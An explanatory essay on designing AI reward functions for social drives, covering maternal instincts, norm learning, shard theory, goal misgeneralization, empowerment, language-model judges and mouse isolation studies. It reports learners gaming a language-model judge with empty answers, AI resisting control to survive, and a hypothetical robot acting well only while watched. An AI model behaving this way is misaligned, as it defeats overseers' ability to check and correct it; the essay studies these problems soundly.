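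The detector can also respond to things that don't feel, such as teddy bears. Byrnes counts Blake Lemoine's attempts to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot, as an example, though others would dispute that. He has no opinion on whether people who campaign for insects are making the same mistake, which depends on whether insects are sentient. A designer can't avoid such questions, since any detector will respond to some creatures and not others. Byrnes would tune an AI's detectors to people only, and he expects animals to do reasonably well because most people want them treated well when this requires no sacrifice. Anyone who thinks that animals matter in their own right will find this inadequate.

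Sympathy Reward can also reward a learner for ignoring people's suffering. Suppose that thinking about a friend in pain brings −5, that helping ends the pain but brings −2 for the effort, and that thinking about something else brings 0. The learner does best by thinking about something else. Kingsford's robot could escape a sad face by leaving the room, but this learner only has to shift its attention. It could also persuade itself that the friend deserves the pain or is exaggerating.

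Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever pay attention to suffering. He suggests that pride in being compassionate, anxiety that draws their attention back, love, and a general interest in other people play a part. He also observes that people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than if the suffering had never happened, which he attributes to Approval Reward. In the example, a bonus of more than 2 would make helping the best choice.

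A programmer might instead calculate the reward from everything the learner believes about people, including beliefs it isn't currently thinking about. The learner then couldn't increase its reward by changing the subject, but it could still avoid bad news by never asking the friend how he is.

### Maternal instincts

At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", a prominent recent description of a reward for other people's wellbeing. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* reports that he expects AI systems to become much smarter than people and to find ways around attempts to subdue them. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that he thinks they will resist control because smart agents will soon adopt the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. The only case he knows of a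 less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants AI to care about us as a mother cares about her baby.

Hinton said he doesn't know how to do this technically but that researchers should work on it, according to Entrepreneur. His proposal is a research goal rather than a design, and mothers are his evidence that it is achievable. In his reply, LeCun also mentioned that evolution had hardwired parenting instincts into humans, according to TechSpot.

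Other descriptions of the goal are no easier to turn into code. Fortune (2025) describes an AI that treats less powerful humans with sympathy, and Crest Africa quotes Hinton as saying, "We need to make them have empathy toward us." In the experiments by Yoshida and Man, "empathy" covers both observing a partner's hunger and being affected by it, but only the agents that were affected by it helped. An illuminem essay that develops the proposal from biology adds that maternal behaviour involves more than kindness.

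At least seven reward functions would fit a loving mother:

| What brings reward | What a very capable "mother" might do |
|---|---|
| The crying stops | Sedate the child |
| The child is close by | Stop it from leaving home |
| The child loves her | Keep it dependent on her |
| The child feels happy | Give it pleasures it doesn't want |
| The child is alive and healthy | Forbid anything risky |
| The child gets what it asks for | Hand over the matches |
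| The child learns to manage without her | Refuse help it badly needs |

An ordinary mother probably has several of these motives, which restrain one another, and only limited power to act on them. Her instincts also favour her own child, sometimes at the expense of other people's children, so a programmer would have to specify who counts as the baby.

"Controlled by her baby" is also ambiguous. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides what the crying means, and she has the baby vaccinated without its consent. An AI with this relationship to humanity might look after us well but give us little say. Hinton could fairly reply that this would still be better than being replaced.

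He also argues that the instinct would last, because most caring AI mothers wouldn't want us to die and so wouldn't want to get rid of it. This is reasonable for an AI that already cares whether we live, since it could foresee what it might do if it stopped caring. But an AI with any of the seven rewards would have a similar reason to keep its own, including the one that leads it to stop the crying with sedatives. People also sometimes choose to weaken their own rewards. Byrnes's example in *Reward Function Design* is an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. An AI mother that found our suffering hard to bear might likewise decide to weaken its own reaction to it.

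## What learning, culture and language add to the reward function

Two sisters could have rather different social rewards and still bring up their children in much the same way. Neither is likely to sedate a crying child or forbid it to leave home. So the choice among candidate rewards may matter less in practice than the household robot example suggests. Perhaps upbringing supplies whatever the reward function leaves out, or people develop motives that go beyond their rewards. Perhaps one general drive could replace the whole list. A programmer who has a language model could also ask it what "likes social interaction" means.

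### Learning norms from other people

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit mental machinery specifically for social norms. One part works out the local rules, and another makes people want to follow them and punish anyone who doesn't. An inherited motive to follow norms would explain why people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Heyes argues that learning mechanisms we share with other animals could produce the same behaviour.

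Heyes cites experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In another experiment, children between 4 and 13 heard that one kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, as if people should do what most of their group does. Heyes also doubts that humans have a special drive to punish rule-breakers. People will pay to punish them in laboratory games but seldom punish them in everyday life when nobody is watching, so the players may partly be trying to impress the experimenter.

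If general learning can produce norms, the details of social reward might hardly matter. Genes don't specify a reward for reading, yet most children in literate societies learn to read, because adults have had a long time to find methods that work. Methods of teaching kindness could have improved in the same way. Parents also adjust to each child, and will try something else if praise has no effect. A programmer could then give a robot a few broad social tendencies and leave the rest to a good upbringing.

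A person who has learned how to behave still needs some motivation to behave that way. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a reply to her critics, Heyes (2022) describes compliance as the part of a person's behaviour that other people's positive or negative reactions maintain. To write a reward function, the programmer needs to know what makes a reaction positive. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise her account as saying that people act in ways likely to gain approval and avoid disapproval. That brings approval, one of the candidate rewards, back into the theory, but approval could still mean signals, feelings or beliefs.

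Suppose the three-year-old hits her brother while playing with her aunt. The next table shows how three responses would probably affect her if she had only one of the candidate rewards.

| What the aunt does | Eye contact | Attention | Approval | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scolds her face to face | Encourages hitting | Encourages hitting | Discourages it | Discourages it if the aunt seems upset |
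| Ignores her for ten minutes | Discourages it | Discourages it | Discourages it if she takes it as disapproval | No effect |
| Looks at the brother and calmly explains that he is in pain | No effect | Encourages hitting | No effect | Discourages it |

No response in the table works for all four girls. A patient aunt could still find one for each girl, which supports the cultural argument. However, she would be teaching each girl to stop hitting for a different reason, and the girl who stopped to keep her aunt's attention would have no reason to stop once hitting brought more of it. The argument is also weaker for robots than for children. If our child-rearing methods have adapted to human rewards, a machine with a different reward would receive lessons that suit another kind of learner.

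Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues the point about motivation with an example in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023). He imagines talking to a colleague who doesn't know their contract will soon end, but who will shortly receive a formal letter about it. Birch tells himself not to mention it, but a feeling builds up until he has to. He expects only discomfort from speaking, so simple learning from past rewards doesn't seem to explain the pressure. A liking for predictable situations, which Heyes also includes in her account, would favour staying silent. The norm also differs from a skill that has become automatic, because a good tennis player can choose to play badly against a child, but Birch can't choose to stop feeling the pressure.

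In *"I Should" Versus "I Want To"*, Theriault (2023) asked whether Heyes's theory could explain how obligation feels. In the earlier paper *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2020) distinguished wanting other people's regard from feeling obliged to behave in a certain way.

Heyes agrees with Birch and Theriault that her framework says far too little about feeling and motivation, and explains that she is "a psychologist of thinking rather than feeling". She is less sure about Birch's example. She thinks that in his position she would feel a general sense of conflict, as she does when she can't decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. But a conflict needs a motive on each side. Self-interest explains why she would keep quiet, but not why she would want to speak. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would explain that, because the thought of the colleague opening the letter is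 unpleasant, and so would pride in being honest. Sympathy and pride could lead to different behaviour if, for example, the colleague would be happier never finding out.

Other researchers are also undecided about how much to attribute to genes. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) accept many of Heyes's criticisms of the inherited-norms theory but find her alternative too minimal. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* finds no convincing case yet for a motive unique to norms, though it doesn't rule one out.

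### A reader's question to Byrnes

A reader raised Heyes's theory with Byrnes in an online discussion. Byrnes had claimed that people imitate others because they want to, and that the wanting ultimately comes from reward. The reader offered object permanence as a counterexample. Babies gradually learn that a hidden toy still exists, but they don't seem to learn it for any reward. According to the reader, they absorb it from adults who take it for granted. If children absorbed kindness this way too, it might be sturdier than a reward-based theory would predict.

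Byrnes doubted the example because no culture treats hidden objects as if they had vanished, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that culture teaches object permanence. He also mentioned a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as though hidden objects persisted. His main answer was that kindness, unlike a belief about hidden objects, is a choice. Everyone knows that they could be mean or dishonest, so people choose to be kind in each encounter, and that choice depends on what they want.

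Byrnes distinguishes imitation that helps you satisfy an existing desire from imitation that gives you a new one. If you watch someone take an apple from a cupboard and then take one yourself, you already wanted an apple and have only learned where to find it. But you might start skateboarding because the children you admire skateboard, and then the desire itself is new. Byrnes attributes this second kind of imitation to human social instincts, so he agrees that culture can create desires but thinks it needs an innate drive to do so.

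The reader conceded most of this but still wondered whether early imitation might shape the social drives themselves. Byrnes's answer doesn't settle that, but it does separate knowing a custom from wanting to follow it, which the phrase "culture teaches us" tends to conflate. A child can learn from mere exposure that people in her town queue for the bus, and she could use that knowledge either to take her turn or to push in.

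Heyes tests where a mental capacity comes from by asking whether children's surroundings contain enough information to explain how it varies with age and between individuals, societies and species. That test could show that her account of how children acquire norms is right, but not that the choice of social reward makes little difference. For that, we would need learners with different social rewards who received the same upbringing and still behaved like each other when they had a new way to profit from treating people badly.

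### Shard theory

People who refuse addictive drugs show that a reward function doesn't dictate what its owner wants. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope built shard theory around this fact. In their theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions just led to it, but the learner doesn't automatically pursue reward itself. Over time, this strengthening builds up many separate tendencies, or shards, each active in certain situations. A baby who tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. Later she may plan to get some, and eventually she may care about the friends she used to drink it with.

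A common learning rule shows what they mean. Let $\theta$ stand for the learner's adjustable connections and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, the rule changes the connections by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The last factor is the direction of change that would make the action more likely, and $r$ determines how far to move in that direction, or whether to move the opposite way. Nothing in the rule requires the learner to have any concept of reward, let alone to want it.

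Turner and Pope hope that fairly simple rewards and a rich childhood are enough to produce humane values. Once a child cares about her friends, she will avoid experiences that she expects would stop her caring. If this is right, a programmer might not need to find the exact human reward function.

Sometimes the choice among the four candidates makes no difference. Suppose four clumsy household robots have identical connections and make the same sequence of random choices, but each is trained on a different candidate reward. Each of their three possible acts earns the same reward under every candidate, so every update is the same and the robots end up with identical motives. If they then stopped learning, or carefully avoided anything that might change them, they would stay identical even after they became able to break vases.

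In childhood, the signals rarely coincide so neatly. Suppose each robot knocks over a vase by accident. The robot rewarded for eye contact and the one rewarded for attention become more likely to break vases, and the other two become less likely to. From then on, the four have different histories. Byrnes agrees with shard theorists that genes can specify little beyond the rewards, the learning algorithm and a few reactions. But he thinks a thousand brain-like learners with a thousand different reward functions could end up with very different desires, even if they all behaved alike for a while.

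Shard theory is therefore mainly about how a reward function differs from the motives it produces, and it gives good reasons to think they differ greatly. It doesn't make "likes social interaction" any more specific, and a programmer who accepts the theory still has to write a function that returns $r$.

### The coin experiment

We also can't tell what motive the four identical robots would share from their rewards, because all four rewards have been the same for everything that has happened so far. Researchers have studied a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles and monsters to reach a coin.

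Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on game levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, and the program learned to do so reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, even though the reward function had been correct throughout. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a learner keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

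Other programs showed the same problem. One learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept running to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although nobody had specified that colour mattered more than shape. In a third game, programs earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. They had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they often collected every key before opening the remaining chests.

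Langosco and colleagues suggest that learners pick up a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. "Run right" is presumably easier to learn than "find the coin". Similarly, a child whose aunt always smiles when happy might come to care about smiles, whether the child's reward function responds to the aunt's smiles or to her happiness.

Later work reproduced the failure and found ways to reduce it. *CoinRun* (2023) measured how often a program would get the coin by accident. A program trained in the standard way got it in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored the coin, and the small difference could have come from better dodging of monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, which produced a program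 that could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels.

The 2% result is encouraging for shard theory because it shows that a little variety in training can be enough to teach a learner the intended goal. But it also suggests that rare events can have a large effect on what a learner comes to want. If children learn at all like these programs, an aunt's occasional anger or an unseen act of kindness could matter a great deal, and the reward function determines what they learn from it. However, a game with one coin is a poor model of childhood, and these programs could not reflect on their goals.

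Designers also have to decide how long reward should keep shaping an AI's desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that if reward shapes them too thoroughly, the AI will exploit any flaw in the reward function, but if it shapes them too little, the outcome depends on accidents of the AI's early history and on how it extends old concepts to new situations. Shard theorists are in effect relying on early values to resist later reward, so those values would need to be good when they become fixed. The most persuasive evidence for their view would be learners with different simple rewards, raised in the same varied environment, that all became reliably considerate and stayed so after they gained more options.

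### Empowerment as the one drive

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks that most human drives come from a single source. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that people seek knowledge, status, influence and even fun because these increase their ability to affect the future. He builds on a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines empowerment as the information capacity of an agent's "actuation channel", which is roughly how much the agent's choice of actions could affect what happens next. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ the state that follows, its empowerment in state $s$ is

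$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. In a world without chance, the maximum is $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

Suppose the girl can bring about 4 outcomes alone, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If her aunt will fetch things, open doors and play whatever game the girl suggests, she might bring about 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. The girl would then seek out her aunt's company even with no social term in her reward function. Cannell argues that the wish for status arises similarly, because much of anyone's control over the future depends on other people.

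Simulated agents with rewards of this kind have learned to walk, open doors and escape predators. But an agent that maximises its influence over its own sensory input can score well in front of a mirror, where every movement changes what it sees. Cannell therefore prefers to measure influence over the state of the world.

Empowerment has some unattractive implications as a theory of what makes company rewarding. It implies that an aunt who can't refuse the girl anything, and so might give her 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, would be better company than an aunt with a will of her own. Cannell says that an infant's general learning signal can't distinguish the hidden variables that represent its own limbs from those that represent beliefs in other people's minds, and that it drives the infant to control all the important ones. On this account, the infant would try to control other people's beliefs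 as it controls its limbs, which is close to a definition of manipulation.

Cannell excludes sexual attraction and "empathy/love/altruism mechanisms" from what he thinks empowerment explains, and those include most of what a programmer would want from a sociable robot. He told Byrnes that much of the remaining research is reverse-engineering such mechanisms. Byrnes guessed that fully describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell thought that sounded reasonable.

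Their disagreement is mostly about status, play and other drives that Cannell would derive from empowerment. Byrnes objects that a baby can't work out what will empower it. Even an adult may not know whether carrying lock picks will empower her, since they could help if she gets locked out but would look bad if the police searched her. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes concludes that evolution supplied separate drives that tend to increase empowerment, and that calling them all approximations to empowerment explains almost nothing about how any of them works.

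Cannell replies that babies need only estimate their options from what they currently know, and that an agent seeking options in a bat's body would end up flapping its wings. Byrnes and Cannell also interpret heritability differently. Byrnes thinks people would not differ genetically in how much they care about status if they had all simply learned that status is useful. Cannell answers that genes might set the balance between curiosity and control, which would affect how much status a child learned to want.

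A mathematical result gives another reason not to rely on empowerment alone. David Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its actions, the reverse of empowerment. Abel has proved that no agent can maximize both, according to Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026). The theorem allows an agent to have a good deal of each, but a reward for control doesn't encourage openness to influence, which is a large part of what people value in a companion.

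Cannell proposes rewarding AI for other people's empowerment. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues tested something similar in a small grid world, rewarding an assistant for the number of states that another agent could reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent without being given that agent's goal. But when the assistant planned too few steps ahead, it blocked a narrow tunnel that led to the goal, because the tunnel itself offered few options.

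Byrnes worries that an AI that valued only people's options would discourage them from giving up options for things they want, such as a long holiday or a friendship that ties them to one city. It might even prefer to change people so that they no longer wanted to make such choices. Cannell suggests that the AI could aim for people's empowerment on a fixed date, regardless of what they did with it afterwards, and Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the specific problem he raised. Cannell would also add a learned model of people's short-term wants, which may well be sensible but brings back the problem of specifying those wants.

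The theory would gain support if an agent that started with only empowerment and curiosity came to enjoy company in the ways that children do. The support would be especially strong if the agent became fond of a baby brother who couldn't do anything for it. However, Byrnes points out that people feel envy and anger towards fictional characters, over whom they can gain no power. When a social reaction persists where it is of no use, that is some evidence that it has its own innate source, though people may instead have learned a rule that is too general.

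### Asking a language model what the phrase means

All the candidates so far define the reward in terms of something simpler, on the assumption that a programmer must spell it out that way. With modern language models, this no longer seems necessary. Such a model has learned from a large amount of human writing how people use "likes social interaction" and what they take for granted when they use it. Given a description of the household robot's seven afternoons, it would presumably judge that a loop of recorded faces isn't company and that people don't want a friend who breaks vases. A programmer could turn that judgment into a number and use it as the reward.

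In 2023, Minae Kwon and colleagues had some success with this approach. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, a description of the behaviour they wanted and used its judgements of a learning program's behaviour as the reward. In one task, the program negotiated over how to divide some objects, and the description asked for a particular style, such as stubborn or versatile. The program learned the style better than one whose reward came from conventional training on labelled examples. A language model can therefore supply many of the assumptions about ordinary people that the phrase leaves out.

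Using a language model to score behavior still requires resolving the ambiguities. "Does this robot like social interaction?" and "Is this robot good company?" could get different answers about a robot that breaks vases, so the wording of the question partly determines which candidate reward is used. If a flatterer gets 7 out of 10 and a companion who gives honest criticism gets 6, the scoring implicitly gives weight to approval, whether or not the programmer noticed.

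The more serious problem arises when a capable learner searches for high scores. A judge can interpret a phrase correctly in ordinary conversation and still score a few strange cases far too high. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 exploits a fault that adds 100 points. A learner that considers 10 plans will miss the fault about 99.9% of the time. With the same judge, a learner that considers a million plans will find about 100 that exploit the fault, and it will choose one of them whether or not the plan is good.

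Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022 with reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's preferences between answers. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked them against the large one. When they picked the best of many candidate answers, the true score followed approximately

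$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection had moved the answers from those the language model would normally give, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger reward models did better, so improvement in the judge does help. These models had learned from comparisons and were not following a written description, but the same selection for errors should affect any imperfect judge.

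Yulai Zhao and colleagues published a more direct example in 2025. They used a language model to judge whether a learner's answers matched a reference answer, and trained the learner on its verdicts. In one run the learner stopped solving the problems and wrote only a short opening phrase such as "let's solve this step by step", which the judge often accepted as correct. Sometimes a single punctuation mark was enough. The judge's language ability was surely sufficient to distinguish a colon from the solution to a maths problem, and it would probably have done so if asked directly.

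Zhao and colleagues then trained a new judge on examples of empty answers, and it largely stopped accepting them. One could keep retraining the judge this way, and perhaps let users report problems, as Silver and Sutton suggest, so that the judge improves as the learner does. A commenter on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* expects such repairs to work in the vast majority of ordinary cases but fail in extreme ones, which nobody has tested.

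The judge also has only the information it is given, so the learner can behave well in a transcript and badly elsewhere, or influence the owner whose account of the day the judge relies on.

None of this rules out a language model as the judge. It is easy to spot a learner exploiting a fault in a maths test, and a judge that could see the learner's plans as well as its behaviour would be harder to fool. The proposal would deserve much more confidence if a capable learner trained against such a judge for a long time, with every opportunity to cheat, and independent people who could see everything it did still found it better company as its score rose.

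## Experiments that tell candidate reward functions apart

A robot that plays with its owner every afternoon gives no evidence about which of the four rewards it has, because all four would make it play. A choice counts as evidence only if the candidates disagree about how likely it was. For an observed choice $x$ and two candidates $R_1$ and $R_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid x)}{P(R_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \frac{P(x \mid R_1)}{P(x \mid R_2)}$$

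If both rewards make the choice equally likely, the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change, even after a thousand such choices. An experimenter should therefore look for choices where this factor is far from 1.

### Testing the household robot

We can illustrate this with the invented scores for the household robot's seven options. Suppose we initially give each of the four rewards a probability of one quarter, and the robot chooses an act with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of that act's score.

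We first let it choose between breaking a vase and playing, and it plays. A robot with the eye contact reward would do that 27% of the time, and one with the attention reward 12% of the time. With either of the other two rewards, it would play more than 99% of the time. We then let it choose between flattery and play, and it plays again. The probabilities change as follows:

| | Eye contact | Attention | Approval | Wellbeing |
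|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After it plays instead of breaking a vase | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| After it also plays instead of flattering | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The vase case can't distinguish a reward for approval from a reward for wellbeing, because it scores −2 under both. Flattery distinguishes them well, but it is a poor test for eye contact, since a robot rewarded for eye contact gets as much reward from flattery as from play.

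After two tests, the wellbeing reward function has a probability of 0.76, but a third test could still make it unlikely. Suppose we let the robot choose between playing and repairing the heating while its owner goes out. The probability rises to 0.98 if the robot does the repair and falls to 0.28 if it stays to play.

The numbers also depend on how erratic we think the robot is. If we divide all its scores by 10 before calculating its choices, which makes it much more erratic, the vase test raises approval and wellbeing only to 0.29 each.

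A more serious problem is that a learner can make the right choices for ulterior reasons. A fifth candidate could be a robot that wants attention but expects the engineers to retrain it if it misbehaves in front of them. While they watch, it chooses exactly as the wellbeing robot would. If all five candidates start with a probability of 0.2, the wellbeing robot and this one each have a probability of 0.43 after the two tests, and further tests of the same kind will never separate them. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that a ruthless AI that fears getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Tests are more informative when the learner can't recognise them or can't yet plan that far ahead. Otherwise, the investigator needs evidence from inside the learner.

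### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh show how an experimenter who can build any environment she likes could find out everything about a reward that affects behaviour. She offers the learner pairs of states until she has found the one it likes best and the one it likes least. For every other state $s$, she then offers a gamble. The learner can stay in $s$ for good, or it can accept a probability $\alpha$ of ending up in the worst state and $1-\alpha$ of ending up in the best. If it is indifferent, then

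$$R(s) = \alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max}$$

Each choice shows whether $\alpha$ is too high or too low, so she can halve the range every time, and ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. She can also test all the states at once, which keeps the number of environments small. With the three-year-old, though, she would have to offer the child a choice between a lifetime of silent attention and a gamble that gives either the best possible company or the worst.

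Amin and Singh's example with mazes is more realistic. An animal always takes the shortest route to one square, $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also like a square $y$ that it passes on the way. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out that it also likes $y$, and prefers $y$ to $x$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. Amin and Singh then simulated an agent in a maze of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With only one maze, even their best method got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

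Cao and colleagues explain why a change of discount factor can help too. Behaviour reveals how much an act is worth in total, but not how much of the reward comes at once and how much comes later. Suppose that showing a drawing brings the girl a reward of $x$ now and $y$ one step later. If we could observe her with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, we might find that

$$x + 0.9y = 5.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + 0.5y = 3.5$$

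which gives $y = 5$ and $x = 1$. Nobody can set a girl's discount factor, but an engineer can set a robot's.

The two settings must also differ enough. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the true totals would be 5.5 and 5.45. An investigator who slightly misjudged the second as 5.40 would conclude that $y = 10$ and $x = -3.5$, so that the girl dislikes showing drawings and does it only for what follows. Cao and colleagues note more generally that investigators always have to estimate behaviour from limited data, and that small errors can ruin the result when the environments are too similar.

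The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. A reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first, even after unlimited feedback.

Which test is most informative depends on the reward, which the investigator doesn't know yet, so Villin and colleagues try every available environment before they start choosing between them. From then on, their guarantee improves roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In environments outside that set, some error may remain no matter how long they continue. They also assume that the investigator knows how erratic the learner is, and a wrong guess adds to the error, as it did with the vase.

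Knowing the reward would not be enough to predict every choice, because learners can differ in their beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. A doctor then deploys it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they imply different choices of treatment for these patients. From past behaviour, we can infer only that the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. In other cases, such limits rule out some decisions, especially when the new situation was common in the old environment.

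### Social need in mice

Physiologists can get evidence that behaviour alone doesn't provide. Nobody had identified a social equivalent of a full stomach, but Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found something close to one in mice.

They first took adult female mice that lived with their sisters and housed one alone for up to five days. On the first, third and fifth days, they put her in a new cage with a former cagemate for ten minutes and measured how long she spent approaching, sniffing, grooming and crawling under the other mouse. They used females because males tend to fight or mate after isolation.

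In all six strains tested, isolated mice interacted more than before, and the increase grew with the length of isolation until it levelled off after about five days. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over those five days. The isolated mice showed no more interest than usual in objects and were no more anxious on standard tests, which counts against a general craving for stimulation. But the strength of the reaction to isolation differed greatly between strains. It was very strong in FVB, moderate in the common laboratory strain C57, and weak in two others.

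The team then implanted tiny lenses to watch neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group, which they call isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone, went quiet when a companion arrived, and became active again when the companion left. Another group, the reunion neurons, showed the opposite pattern. The more active a mouse's isolation neurons were, the more she interacted at the reunion. Food, restraint and encounters with strangers or pups did not produce the same patterns.

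To find out what the cells do, Liu and colleagues used light to switch them on and off:

| Cells | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons | Mice that already had company sought more of it, and mice avoided the place where this happened | Isolated mice interacted less at the reunion |
| Reunion neurons | Isolated mice interacted less at the reunion, and mice preferred the place where this happened | No increase in interaction |

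The mice's choice of place is better evidence about reward than a preference for looking at something, because the mice acted to escape one signal and get the other. About 80% of the reunion neurons are of an inhibitory type, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company could switch off the need for company much as a meal switches off hunger. If so, switching off the reunion neurons should have made isolated mice interact more, but it didn't. The team suggests that it missed some of the reunion neurons or that mice have another way to become satiated.

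Different connections in the circuit also have different effects. Stimulating only the fibres that run from the isolation neurons to the habenula, a region that processes unpleasant experiences, made mice avoid the place where they were stimulated but did not make them more sociable. Stimulating the fibres to another region reduced their eating without seeming unpleasant. "Loneliness feels bad" and "loneliness makes a mouse seek company" may therefore describe different connections.

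### Which signal satisfies the mice

The next experiments come closest to separating candidate rewards for company in an animal. Liu and colleagues divided a cage with a slotted plastic barrier, with one mouse on one side and two of her sisters on the other. She could hear and smell them but not touch them. After three days, she interacted with them about as much as a mouse who had been completely alone, so hearing and smelling them had not satisfied her.

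Sight didn't seem to matter either. FVB mice go blind, but a sighted version of the strain reacted to isolation just as strongly. Mice with a mutation that impairs their sense of pheromones also reacted and became satiated normally.

Touch did matter. Isolated mice given a drug that dulls touch in the skin before a reunion took longer to become satiated. Mice that lacked certain touch neurons from birth reacted less to isolation but still reacted, which suggests that other touch neurons also contribute.

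The team then tested the effect of touch without company. After a day alone, FVB mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare plastic one, while mice kept with others had no preference. Isolated mice sought company less after thirty trips through a fur-lined tunnel, which took about ten minutes, but not after thirty trips through a bare one. In a small sample of recorded cells, the soft tunnel inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

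For these mice, the results rule out eye contact as the signal that satisfies the need, and they show that attention, approval and another mouse's wellbeing are unnecessary for satisfying at least part of it, since the tunnel involved none of these. The experiments don't show that touch is the only social reward. Most of the reunion neurons did not respond to the tunnel, and company may bring other rewards unrelated to making up for isolation.

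The danger of having to list the features in advance is that the list may omit the right one. Gentle touch was not among the household robot's four candidates, so an investigator who had tested only those four on mice would have found the one that best imitated touch.

The answer may not apply to other mice, let alone to people. Isolated C57 mice showed no preference for the soft tunnel, so touch may matter less to them. *The neuroscience of unmet social needs* (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2019) cites an experiment in which isolated starlings worked when the only reward was a picture of another starling. People often get comfort from a telephone call, and they can feel lonely on a packed train. The human hypothalamus may contain similar cells, but they could respond to a voice or to a thought about a friend, and a programmer needs to know which inputs they respond to.

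### Isolating people

Tomova and colleagues also explain why the animal results are hard to compare with earlier human research. The animal experiments isolated their subjects, whereas the human studies usually examined people who had just been rejected or who had been lonely for a long time. Rejection is a hostile act as well as a loss of company, and it leads some people to seek others out and some to withdraw. Chronic loneliness usually goes with less social motivation, whereas a short period alone makes rodents more sociable.

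In an experiment published in 2020, Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and their colleagues had forty adults spend ten hours alone, without their phones or social media, and on another day go ten hours without food. After each session, the participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of food, of people enjoying each other's company, and of flowers.

After isolation, people reported feeling lonely and craving company. A midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons responded more to social pictures after isolation and to food pictures after fasting. The response was stronger in people who reported more craving. Activity in other regions, including the striatum, differed between the two cravings.

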